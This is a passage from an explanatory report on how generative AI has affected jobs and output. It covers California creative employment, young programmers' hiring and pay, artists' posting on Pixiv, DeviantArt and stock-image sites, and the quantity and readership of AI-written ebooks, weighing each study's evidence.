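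The strikes may also have distorted Makridis's results. Actors belong to the low-exposure group, so if they earned less in 2023, the more exposed occupations would look better by comparison. That would fit the modest gain in 2023 that faded in 2024, although the writers' strike would have had the opposite effect.

If film work is moving abroad, film jobs should increase in the countries that receive it, whereas AI would tend to reduce jobs there too. Moves between US states allow a similar test, because studios in Georgia and California can buy the same AI software. California lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14% of the total, between late 2022 and 2025. Otis College estimates that half of this loss, 57,000 jobs, was specific to the state, meaning it exceeded what national trends in the same industries would predict. High costs are a plausible reason, since California's prices are about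 11% above the national average overall and more than 50% above it for housing.

The college also checked whether California had fallen behind because its firms adopted AI faster. If so, the state should have fallen furthest behind in the industries most exposed to AI, and it did not. But the 57,000 figure is doubtful, because the largest state-specific losses the report lists are 4,500 jobs each, and nine sectors with losses of that size would total only 40,500.

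A bigger problem is that this method cannot rule out AI as a cause of the other half. If AI cut film jobs across the country, the calculation would count those losses as an industry trend. The report gives good evidence that California has problems of its own, but its evidence that AI had no effect nationally is weaker and doesn't fully support the conclusion that AI "isn't responsible" for the decline.

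Newspapers and magazines have been losing jobs for decades. If AI has added to these losses, publishing should have lost jobs faster after 2022 rather than at roughly the old pace. Politano attributes part of the decline in publishing to the old trend. The break that Palmedo and colleagues found in late 2022 doesn't show whether publishing's losses sped up, because it applies to film, publishing and broadcasting combined. Their publishing category also includes software publishers, whose growth could have hidden the decline of print in earlier years.

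Print's decline also cannot explain the recent downturn in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design jobs. Employment in these fields was fairly stable beforehand, which makes AI a more plausible cause, though advertisers' move away from traditional television and radio is another possible cause.

If audiences are moving from studios to individual creators on social media, payroll jobs should fall while self-employment rises. Payroll counts exclude people who film, edit and publish their own videos, unless they also work for an employer. The rise in writers and artists in household data and the move of advertising money to shorter, cheaper online formats are both consistent with this shift. If AI were simply replacing creative workers, self-employed creators should also be losing work, as many freelance writers and illustrators have.

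The two causes overlap because AI makes it easier for one person to do the work of a team. Otis College says that the shift from specialist teams to solo generalists began before generative AI, and that AI is speeding it up. One video editor told its researchers, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," and added that there had been plenty of talk about the great tools available instead.

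## What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay?

The number of programmers employed in the US has kept growing slowly since ChatGPT came out, but the number of young programmers has fallen sharply. Pay has barely changed. Software firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners while keeping the staff they have. AI probably explains part of this, but it is hard to say how much, because in the year ChatGPT appeared, interest rates also rose, tax rules became less favorable to employing programmers, and the pandemic hiring boom ended.

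### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from ADP's payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month up to June 2026, at firms that used ADP throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022.

They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, which include software development, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

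Software developers follow this pattern closely. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, showed large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. The newsletter writer Yesha Sivan quotes the usual figure for the youngest group, a 20% fall between October 2022 and July 2025, from the study's first edition. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gives almost the same figure, from Stanford's AI Index, but dates the fall from 2024, which is probably the wrong starting date for the same decline.

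Across exposed occupations, the decline came from employers hiring fewer young workers. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before. But because people leave this age group when they turn 26, the number employed falls when hiring slows, even if nobody is dismissed.

### Why a 19% gap does not mean 19% of jobs destroyed

Suppose that in 2022 there were 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and that there are now 89 and 110. If the exposed group had grown as fast as the other, it would also have 110 workers, so it is 21 jobs short, which is 19% of 110. Only 11 of those 21 are jobs that existed in 2022 and have since been lost, while the other 10 were never added.

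One person's career choice can also widen the gap twice. A student who trains as a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed ones, though she has a job either way. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%.

The same caution applies to the claim that the US has 500,000 fewer programming jobs because of AI. The figure comes from *AI and Coder Employment*, by Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026). They used the Current Population Survey to track "coders", workers in programming-heavy occupations, who make up about 3.7% of the workforce. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

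Some of that slowdown could have come from weakness in the industries that employ coders, rather than anything specific to coding. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would be if their numbers had grown at the same rate as other staff in each industry. If the number of other staff at banks grew by 2%, for example, the benchmark assumes that the number of coders at banks also grew by 2%. Relative to this benchmark, growth in the number of coders slowed by about three percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years.

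These are jobs that might have existed, and Crane and Soto reject the interpretation that AI eliminated them. Many would-be coders found other work, and some may be using their programming skills in management or other occupations that the study doesn't count as coding.

### Pay has changed much less than hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has grown at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and Crane and Soto find no break in coders' average wages in 2022. Young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time. This could be because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay went up. Starting pay is less prone to this distortion, and it shows no clear link with AI exposure among young new hires across all occupations.

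The ADP figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter a lot to many programmers, so they would not show a cut in either. Employers are also slow to change wages, and may find it easier to stop hiring than to offer lower pay. Stable pay is therefore weak evidence that demand for young programmers has held up.

### Where AI does the task and where it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters how people use AI. They used data from Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by occupation and type of use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until the code works. It counts as assistance if the user is learning something, refining a draft with Claude or asking it to check their work.

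Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about ten percentage points lower for each extra standard deviation of automation, roughly the difference between an average occupation and one in the top sixth. The gap was about four points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Assistance was not linked to falling employment, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where assistance was more common.

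This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, since higher interest rates would not obviously hurt young people most in the jobs that AI automates. Employment of exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But the data cover only one company's chatbot, and Claude itself did the sorting.

### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and remote work

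The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. From 2022, US firms had to spread tax deductions for software development costs over several years instead of taking them immediately, which made developers more expensive to employ. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because people learn more slowly when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues.

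Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. They tested each explanation by measuring how much the gap shrank when they accounted for it. They also tested education as an explanation, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and the pandemic disrupted teaching.

| Other explanation | Check | Gap before | Gap after |
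|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Adjust for how strongly each occupation reacts to rates | 17.9 points | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | Adjust for the share of job advertisements offering it | 17.9 points | 15.2 points |
| Overhiring and taxes | Leave out technology firms | 19.3 points | 16.6 points |
| Overhiring and taxes | Leave out computer occupations | 19.3 points | 19.0 points |
| Education | Adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation | 17.9 points | 9.1 points |

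(The starting gap is larger in two of the rows because those checks use a different sample of firms.)

The interest-rate check is limited because its measure of how occupations react to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms.

The checks on overhiring and taxes have a bigger limitation for programmers because they leave out computer occupations. They show that young people in other exposed jobs, such as customer service, also lost ground, but they cannot show why young programmers did.

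Crane and Soto test this more directly. The technology boom and the tax change should have mattered less in industries where fewer than a tenth of workers are coders, such as banking. Yet growth in the number of coders also slowed there, by about three percentage points a year relative to the benchmark. Overhiring could still explain this if all kinds of firms had hired too many programmers in particular. The estimates are also sensitive to the definition of a coder. When Crane and Soto made it a quarter narrower or broader, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

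Overhiring probably explains much of the slowdown at technology firms overall. Crane and Soto found that total employment in coder-heavy industries was close to its pre-pandemic trend. Overhiring explains less of the decline among exposed young workers in general. Their employment rose by about 13 points relative to less exposed peers by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. If overhiring were the only cause, the relative decline should have stopped in late 2022, once it had reversed the 13-point gain, but it has continued for more than three years since then.

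Researchers disagree most openly about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data and found that the link with AI grew stronger while the link with remote work faded. Nobody has explained why the two data sources give different results.

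Adjusting for education is the only check that halves the gap, but the result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure of 9 points is the better estimate of AI's role. But if AI replaces knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. It is therefore better to report a range of 9 to 18 points than either figure alone, though the range still describes a correlation.

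The study's estimate from comparing workers within the same firm has also become less certain. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as a funding squeeze. The first edition found a decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed occupations. With the same rules and the newer data, the decline is about 5% and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

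### Studies that find a smaller effect or none

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes several studies that find little harm. It updates Eckhardt and Goldschlag's work with the household survey and reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked data on AI adoption to workers' outcomes and found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Liu and Webber, in a note for the Federal Reserve, found no evidence that firms advertised fewer jobs after adopting AI.

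Researchers at Ramp found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, mainly at those that spent most per worker. Firms that are already expanding may be more willing to buy new software, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

Most of these results are compatible with a fall in employment among beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall among them hardly moves an average for all ages. Unemployment figures can also miss part of the harm, since a graduate who settles for a job in a shop is not counted as unemployed.

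The American Community Survey, which is large enough to compare workers by age, poses a harder challenge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points in that survey, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the sample leaves out new firms, where some young people may have found work instead. It would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole country. But in professional services, information and finance, where many programmers work, the gaps in the two sources are nearly the same, at 21 and 23 points.

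The timing also counts against AI as the cause of the early losses. Chatbots were weak in 2022, and hiring in exposed occupations was already falling when ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls, the decline among young workers became clear only in 2024. The shortfall that Crane and Soto measured also widened mainly from mid-2024, although a formal test for sudden changes found one in June 2022. Other causes therefore probably explain most of the losses in 2022 and 2023, and AI is a more credible cause of those since.

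### Job listings and recent graduates

Employers are advertising for programmers again, but mostly for experienced ones. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), senior roles made up 69% of software listings on the job site Indeed in early 2026, compared with about 14% of listings across all occupations.

Software job listings have risen by almost 15% since February 2025, while listings overall have fallen by 7%. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes 71% of the increase in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026 to senior roles, and 37% to jobs with AI in the title (some are both). If senior roles already made up about 69% of software listings, other roles must have grown almost as fast, and the recovery was not limited to senior roles. The larger problem for beginners is that few software listings are open to them, since the non-senior roles include mid-level jobs.

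AI skills have become a common requirement. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software listings mentioned AI in April 2026. Listings are an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI makes them easier to write and some employers now post jobs with less intention of filling them. Even after the rebound, there are 27.5% fewer software listings than before the pandemic.

The recovery may already be over. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported, based partly on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, that demand for engineers had stalled. Product managers were doing better, but demand for designers was at a record low.

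The unemployment rate for recent US graduates in all subjects was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. The fall in the number of developers aged 22 to 25 is a closer guide to how computer science graduates are doing, but it does not separate those who are out of work from those who took up a different career.

### Why experience may protect programmers

A new programmer mainly offers what courses and textbooks teach, such as the rules of a programming language and standard ways to sort data or build a web page. AI models have learned the same material from the same kinds of text. A senior programmer also knows things specific to their company, such as why its payment system fails at the end of the month or which old code nobody can safely change. Much of this was never written down. Senior programmers can also tell when code that looks right will cause trouble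 later, a skill that matters more as AI writes more code.

Economists call the first kind of knowledge codified and the second tacit. To test the idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an AI model score about 7,500 job titles on how much they rely on each. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds after adjusting for education, so the result for young workers may reflect graduates' wider difficulties in the job market.

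AI can help junior programmers a great deal and still reduce the need for them. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, people finished a task 56% faster, and the less experienced gained most, according to SIEPR. But suppose a senior spends two hours explaining and checking a job that takes a junior eight. If AI halves the junior's time, the firm still needs the junior for four hours. If the senior can give the job directly to AI and spend the same two hours explaining and checking, the firm doesn't need the junior for it at all. Juniors become seniors by doing routine jobs like this, so the saving may leave firms short of experienced staff later.

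Programmers' total work can still grow. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper software leads people to buy so much more of it that developers' employment rises. If AI halves the labour in each program, programmers have 50% more work when customers want three times as many programs, but a quarter less when customers want only one and a half times as many. The growth in older developers' employment is consistent with this argument, but the extra work need not go to beginners.

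### Whether coding agents threaten senior programmers

The newest tools are coding agents, which take an instruction in plain language and write, run and correct the code themselves. According to Tech Times UK, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reported in October 2026 that agents were involved in one in three proposed changes to projects, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

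Agents have not yet removed the advantage of experience. The rise in software listings began around February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code, and employment of older developers was still above its 2022 level in mid-2026. Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, says that businesses still need developers to supervise automated coding and to guide clients through new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, predict that the profession will survive, even though AI is more capable in it than in any other.

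The prediction depends on AI being unable to learn what senior programmers know, which is less certain than it was. An agent that can search a company's code, old error reports and staff messages can piece together some of what only long-serving programmers used to know. As agents get better at testing their own work, one senior can supervise more of them, so firms will need fewer seniors unless demand for software keeps pace.

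There are faint signs that the losses are spreading to older workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "muted evidence" of the same pattern among AI-exposed workers up to age 34, across all occupations. Employment of developers in their late thirties and forties has grown so far, but it should begin to fall if agents start to replace experienced programmers.

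## Do people create less when AI competes with them?

Artists who don't use AI tend to post less once AI images arrive on the websites where they share their work. Their posting fell by an estimated tenth or so on one large site and about a fifth on another. It is much less certain that they create less, because most of the studies count posts, and an artist can leave a website while drawing as much as ever. Musicians also kept making good records after file sharing had eliminated much of the income from selling them, which is another reason for doubt.

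### Pixiv before and after an anime generator

The largest study covers Pixiv, a Japanese website where people share drawings in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022 the US company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which could draw in that style for as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. A comic's characters must look the same in every panel, but the generator changed details such as haircuts and shirt buttons from one image to the next.

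Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this contrast in a difference-in-differences comparison. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. In the six months after the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer works than if they had kept pace with the comic artists. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more credible that the generator caused the gap.

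The new competition came mostly from newcomers, who made nearly 90% of the AI images on the site. Fewer than 0.5% of the established creators switched to making mostly AI images. Newcomers who used AI for illustration uploaded about 15 works a month on average, ten times as many as an established illustrator.

A separate study of Pixiv, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2023), found that people with long-standing accounts stayed as active as before. This finding and the 10.1% figure can both be right if illustrators would have posted more without AI, or if those who cut back had newer accounts.

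The most prolific illustrators cut back the most. The top 1%, who had posted at least 12 works a month, uploaded about 15% less, while the less productive half uploaded about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but their data can't confirm this, because Pixiv's AI label doesn't show who used a generator for a rough draft.

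Money also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Among creators whose posts mostly linked to sites where they sold their work, illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% relative to comic artists'. Among other creators, the equivalent fall was 9.4%. But the larger fall reflects a rise in commercial comic artists' uploads, which grew by about 12% over six months relative to those of other comic artists. Commercial illustrators' uploads actually held up slightly better than other illustrators'. The 14.3% figure is therefore right only if commercial illustrators would otherwise have seen the same rise as commercial comic artists.

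Stagnation also depends on whether new people take up drawing. Wei and Tyson counted 69,326 newcomers posting human-made work in the early months of 2022 and 66,463 in the same months of 2023, a fall of about 4%. The number recovered after May 2023, when Pixiv banned AI imitations of a particular artist's style and barred AI work from its subscription service. This fits the idea that AI was discouraging beginners, but the count has no comparison group, and a 4% dip could have many causes.

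All of this happened within about a year of the first good anime generators. Six months is long enough for an artist to become discouraged, but not to retrain or change careers. Generators have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so comics have probably lost much of the protection that made them a useful comparison.

### Lost attention and competition within franchises

Pixiv users can bookmark a work to save it to their own collection. After the launch, new bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30% relative to comics. This hurts artists because people who bookmark free drawings may later pay for a subscription, a commission or a printed book, and because many artists like to know that somebody is looking at their work.

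Kim and colleagues also tested whether artists suffered more where AI images were more common. Most work on Pixiv is fan art based on a franchise such as Pokémon, and AI users favoured some franchises over others. For each franchise, the researchers divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact*, at about 0.6, and almost zero for the manga series *Detective Conan*.

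Their estimates imply that illustrations from a franchise with a score of 0.5 lost about 45% more of their bookmarks than those from a franchise with no AI images. The corresponding difference in uploads was only about 7%, which could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.075). This is good evidence that AI images drew viewers away from human work on the same subject, but only weak evidence that artists produced less as a result.

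If lost attention explains the whole fall in uploads, illustrators overall responded to a 30% loss of attention by posting 10% less. Most of them kept posting for a smaller audience, at least for six months.

Some illustrators instead changed what they posted. Artists on Pixiv describe each work with tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", which viewers use to search. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags AI users had adopted most reduced the most AI-heavy tags from about 20% of their tags to about 18%, while other illustrators used such tags slightly more. Illustrators who drew the franchises that had attracted the most AI images also spread their work across more franchises. For example, a Pokémon artist might start drawing characters from *Naruto* as well.

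These changes were small. The second group added an average of 0.06 franchises a month relative to other illustrators, or about one extra franchise for every 17 illustrators. Artists can also drop the tag "black hair" without changing what they draw, and Kim and colleagues could not examine the pictures. Their results show artists trying to get away from AI images in search results, but it is unclear whether this led to more original work.

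### Did artists stop creating or stop sharing?

An artist who posts less on Pixiv may be posting elsewhere or keeping the work private. Lin (2025), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, examined this possibility using data from DeviantArt, one of the largest art-sharing websites. In November 2022, DeviantArt introduced an image generator, DreamUp, and by default included every artwork on the site in the training data. Lin compared digital artists with people who make jewellery, dolls and other crafts, leaving out anyone who used AI. The digital artists' posts fell by 21% relative to the craftspeople's, or by 14% when Lin limited the influence of extremely busy months.

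About 1,500 of these artists also had professional accounts on Instagram. Among them, digital artists' posts fell by 24% on DeviantArt but by only 6% on Instagram, a drop that was not statistically significant. Lin concludes that artists were withholding work from DeviantArt rather than making less.

That conclusion is plausible, but the Instagram result is too imprecise to establish it. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so a fall as large as the one on Pixiv would fit the data just as well as no fall. Instagram posts are also an imperfect measure of production, since artists can post old pictures and photographs of their studios. Lin also could not include artists who had already closed their DeviantArt accounts, some of whom may have stopped making art altogether.

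The circumstances support Lin's interpretation better than the Instagram figures do. Other image generators had been available for months, but most DeviantArt users began to object only when they learned that their own work was in the training data. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days, but according to Lin, many artists still closed their accounts or stopped posting so that their work would not be "stolen by AI". Lin also found no sign that viewers were paying less attention to human work on DeviantArt, so a shrinking audience is an unlikely explanation. DeviantArt's chief executive has denied a mass exodus and says the community is larger than ever, as Tubefilter reports, but the site could have gained members who use AI while losing some who don't.

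Photographers reacted in much the same way before AI images were competing with them. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash, a website that gives away most of its photographs, released 25,000 of them for training commercial AI systems. The first version of DALL·E appeared the following January. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, found that photographers whose pictures were in the release cut their uploads to Unsplash by about 40% relative to others, and that professionals cut back more than amateurs.

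The Unsplash photographers gave their pictures away, and rival AI images did not yet exist, so they can't have been responding to lost sales or existing competition. They may have feared future competition or resented the use of their work. Either way, a large fall in posts on one website is poor evidence that AI competition reduces creation, because using people's work for training can cause such a fall by itself.

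How a website treats AI also matters. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Huang, Fu and Ghose, compares two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. According to a summary by the Marketing Science Institute, activity on Lofter fell by more than 15%, and the rise on Graffiti Kingdom was temporary. An earlier version of the research found a fall of 40% to 50% on Lofter, which persisted after the platform withdrew the generator. This suggests that creators were reacting to more than the generator's output, since withdrawing it should otherwise have brought at least some of them back.

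According to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), the creators were most worried about being replaced, low-quality work and copyright. Only the first is clearly a fear of competition, so a better policy on consent could bring back some of the missing posts without making AI less capable.

### A marketplace that accepted AI images

Stock-image websites, which license pictures to businesses and journalists, provide a closer test of what happens when creators lose sales. In December 2022 one of the largest announced that it would let artists sell AI images if they labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept its ban on AI images featuring real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this difference to compare markets open to AI, such as pictures of tennis balls, with markets closed to it, such as pictures of Starbucks.

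The table gives newer estimates of how much the open markets changed relative to the closed ones. They come from Goldberg's abstract for the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers gained, because they had more pictures to choose from and bought many more of them. Artists who didn't use AI lost sales even though the market grew rapidly. This is crowding out in the strict sense, and it counts against the hope that all artists can keep selling their work if the market gets bigger.

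The number of artists working without AI fell by almost twice as much as the number of images they made, so those who stayed produced on average about a fifth more images each than artists had before. The artists who left may have been occasional contributors, or those who stayed may have worked harder. Goldberg and Lam believe the weaker artists left, which would explain why the quality of human work rose slightly.

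In the 2025 draft, "quality" means only a computer's estimate, from the image alone, of how likely a picture would have been to sell before AI images arrived. A picture of smiling office workers might score higher than a strange and original photograph.

The evidence on variety is mixed. In the 2025 draft, the variety of images in the open markets rose by about 6%, but variety among images made without AI fell by about 4%. According to the newer abstract, AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, and human artists have moved into niches.

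Much of the fall in human work came before AI images appeared on the website. During the six months the website took to put its new policy into effect, the output of images made without AI was already about 14% lower than in the closed markets, according to the 2025 draft. The fall later reached about 20%. The share of new human-made images that sold had dropped by less than two percentage points in the first six months, so artists seem to have left mainly because of what they expected to happen.

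The figures could exaggerate the loss if photographers moved from open markets to closed ones, since that would lower output in one group and raise it in the other. Goldberg and Lam tried other comparison groups to reduce this problem and found broadly similar results. But they can't tell whether a photographer who left the website stopped taking pictures or found private clients.

### Why good music survived file sharing

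The best historical evidence against the stagnation argument comes from recorded music. In 1999, the file-sharing program Napster made it easy to get songs for free, and revenue from recordings collapsed over the following decade. Economists disagree about how much of the collapse file sharing caused, but several studies that Lin reviews found that it cut sales substantially. In two papers from 2012, the economist Joel Waldfogel found no significant change in the quality of new recorded music after Napster appeared. If creation depended on sales, the supply of good new music should have shrunk.

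Waldfogel's finding doesn't prove that income is irrelevant, because other changes were making music easier to produce at the same time. Quality might have risen without file sharing. Giorcelli and Moser, whom Lin also cites, found that composers in parts of Italy wrote more and better operas after Napoleon's conquests brought copyright law there. Income can evidently matter a great deal in some circumstances. The useful questions are why losing it did so little damage to music and whether the same protections exist against AI.

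Cheaper production was one protection, because musicians with a computer could record at home and release songs online without persuading a record company to pay for a studio. Lower costs matter especially in the arts because nobody knows in advance what will succeed. If one album in a hundred becomes a classic, twice as many albums should include twice as many classics, even if each album earns half as much. Goldberg and Lam cite work by Aguiar and Waldfogel showing that lower production costs have led to more varied and better products.

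AI also lowers costs, which helps some artists. About 11% of the established artists in Lin's DeviantArt sample adopted it, and they then posted 55% to 60% more than similar artists. Home recording helped musicians without giving listeners a substitute for them, but AI gives the same savings to newcomers who never learned to draw. An illustrator who refuses to use AI faces more competition without the lower costs. Whether the newcomers' work makes up for what others no longer produce is a separate question.

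Musicians could also turn to touring, and a free copy of a song could win a listener who later bought a ticket. If 6,000 of a band's 10,000 paying listeners stop buying its albums, it loses 60% of its album sales, but it still has 10,000 people who might come to see it play, and perhaps more as the free copies spread.

An illustrator whose audience turns to AI images, by contrast, loses people who might buy a print, pay for a subscription or commission a portrait. A pirated song could still lead listeners to the band, but an AI picture in an illustrator's style usually doesn't lead anyone to the illustrator. The 30% fall in bookmarks on Pixiv is therefore more worrying than a similar fall in sales would be, because it reduces the audience that other kinds of income depend on. Live performers are better protected than illustrators or studio composers.

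The third protection is that many people create for reasons other than money. On Pixiv, about 97% of established creators did not regularly link to any site where they sold work. They draw because they enjoy it, because they love a particular character or because other people respond. File sharing threatened none of these motives and could even strengthen the last by bringing an unknown musician more listeners.

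AI competes with artists for viewers' response, though they can still enjoy drawing. Non-commercial illustrators on Pixiv cut their uploads by 9.4%, even though they had little or no income there to lose. Many of the Unsplash photographers who cut back had also been giving their pictures away. People who work for free may care more than professionals about credit and consent, since these are part of what they get in return.

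Still, the non-commercial illustrators produced about nine-tenths as much as the comparison with comic artists would predict. AI might also give unpaid creators a reason to attempt more demanding work, as the economic model in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* predicts for people who contribute to a shared resource. But it is harder to work unpaid on a graphic novel, which can take years, than on a fan picture, which can be finished in an evening.

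## Are AI-made books and music adding anything of value?

AI-made books add a little value for readers, but they have not improved the most popular titles. AI-made music adds even less so far. It makes up a third to a half of new uploads on two streaming services, yet people hardly listen to it. Competition from AI can still hurt human creators. Established authors are publishing as many books without AI as before, but in self-published fiction those books now tend to earn less.

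### Why a flood of weaker books can still help readers

A book's success is as hard to predict as an album's, so more books should also mean more successes, unless the extra books are much worse.

Suppose that quality, meaning how strongly a book appeals to readers, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Before AI, 1,000 books come out each month and their average quality is 0. With AI, 3,000 come out and the average drops to −0.3.

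| Quality | Books per month before AI | Books per month with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 159 | 290 |
| Above 2 | 23 | 32 |
| Above 3 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Above 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

A fall in average quality needn't hurt readers, because they don't have to read the average book. They have about 40% more books with a quality above 2 to choose from. But the number of outstanding books, those above 3, rises only from about 16 a year to 17, and at the very top the fall in average quality slightly outweighs the increase in the number of books.

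The result also depends on how much AI books vary. Suppose instead that the 1,000 human books are unchanged, but the 2,000 extra books have an average of −0.45 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. The overall average is still −0.3, but only about four of the extra books are above 1 and practically none are above 2, so they do little for readers. The average therefore can't show whether readers have gained, and researchers look instead at how good the 100th- or 200th-best book is.

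### What happened to ebooks on Amazon

Real releases have grown about as much as in the example. Monthly ebook releases on Amazon tripled, from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, according to Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. (Waldfogel is the economist who found no decline in the quality of new music after Napster.) Growth varied widely by genre. An earlier version from May, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, compares the busiest months of 2022 and 2025 and finds nine times as many travel books, but only about 30% more in literature and fiction.

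To find out how many of these books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged almost nothing published before ChatGPT, which suggests that false alarms are rare. Books with AI text made up 23% of releases in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

Because the total grew so much, these shares imply that the number of books without detected AI didn't fall. It was about 1.3 million in 2022 and just under 1.5 million in 2025. The second figure may be a little high, since a book whose author used AI only in later chapters would count as human-written.

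Readers show much less interest in the AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel measure readership by the number of ratings a book receives, adjusted for how long it has been on sale. Ratings are an imperfect substitute for sales, but they track sales fairly closely. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower.

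The overall pattern resembles the bell-curve example. In the categories where releases grew fastest, the 500th-best book of the month became more popular, but there was no clear change among the top 200. Across Amazon's 30 categories, the top 200 add up to as many as 6,000 titles a month, which probably include most of the new books that readers hear about.

### Weaker authors or weaker tools?

Reimers and Waldfogel find that the lower popularity of AI books is due more to less successful authors using AI than to AI writing badly. In the eight smaller categories where they followed authors over time, AI appeared in more than 40% of books by newcomers but only about 10% of books by authors who had published before 2023. Among those established authors, the less successful were more likely to use it.

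When the same author published books with and without AI, the AI books from 2025 received about 29% fewer ratings. AI may not explain the whole gap, because authors might save their best ideas for the books they write themselves.

The gap for the same author was about 35% in 2023, and Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement since then to better technology. That is plausible, but the change is well within the margin of error. It is clearer that AI books as a whole are catching up, partly because better authors have started using AI. No AI books reached the highest levels of readership in 2023, but a few had by 2025.

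### How much readers gain

Economists measure buyers' gains as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what they pay. A reader who would have paid $10 for a $4 novel gains $6.

Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimates of this gain with each revision. In the January 2026 version, they projected that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit from the book market by a quarter to a half. In the May version, they estimated the gain at 0.4% for books released in 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. In the latest revision, they say only that AI books raised readers' benefit "modestly".

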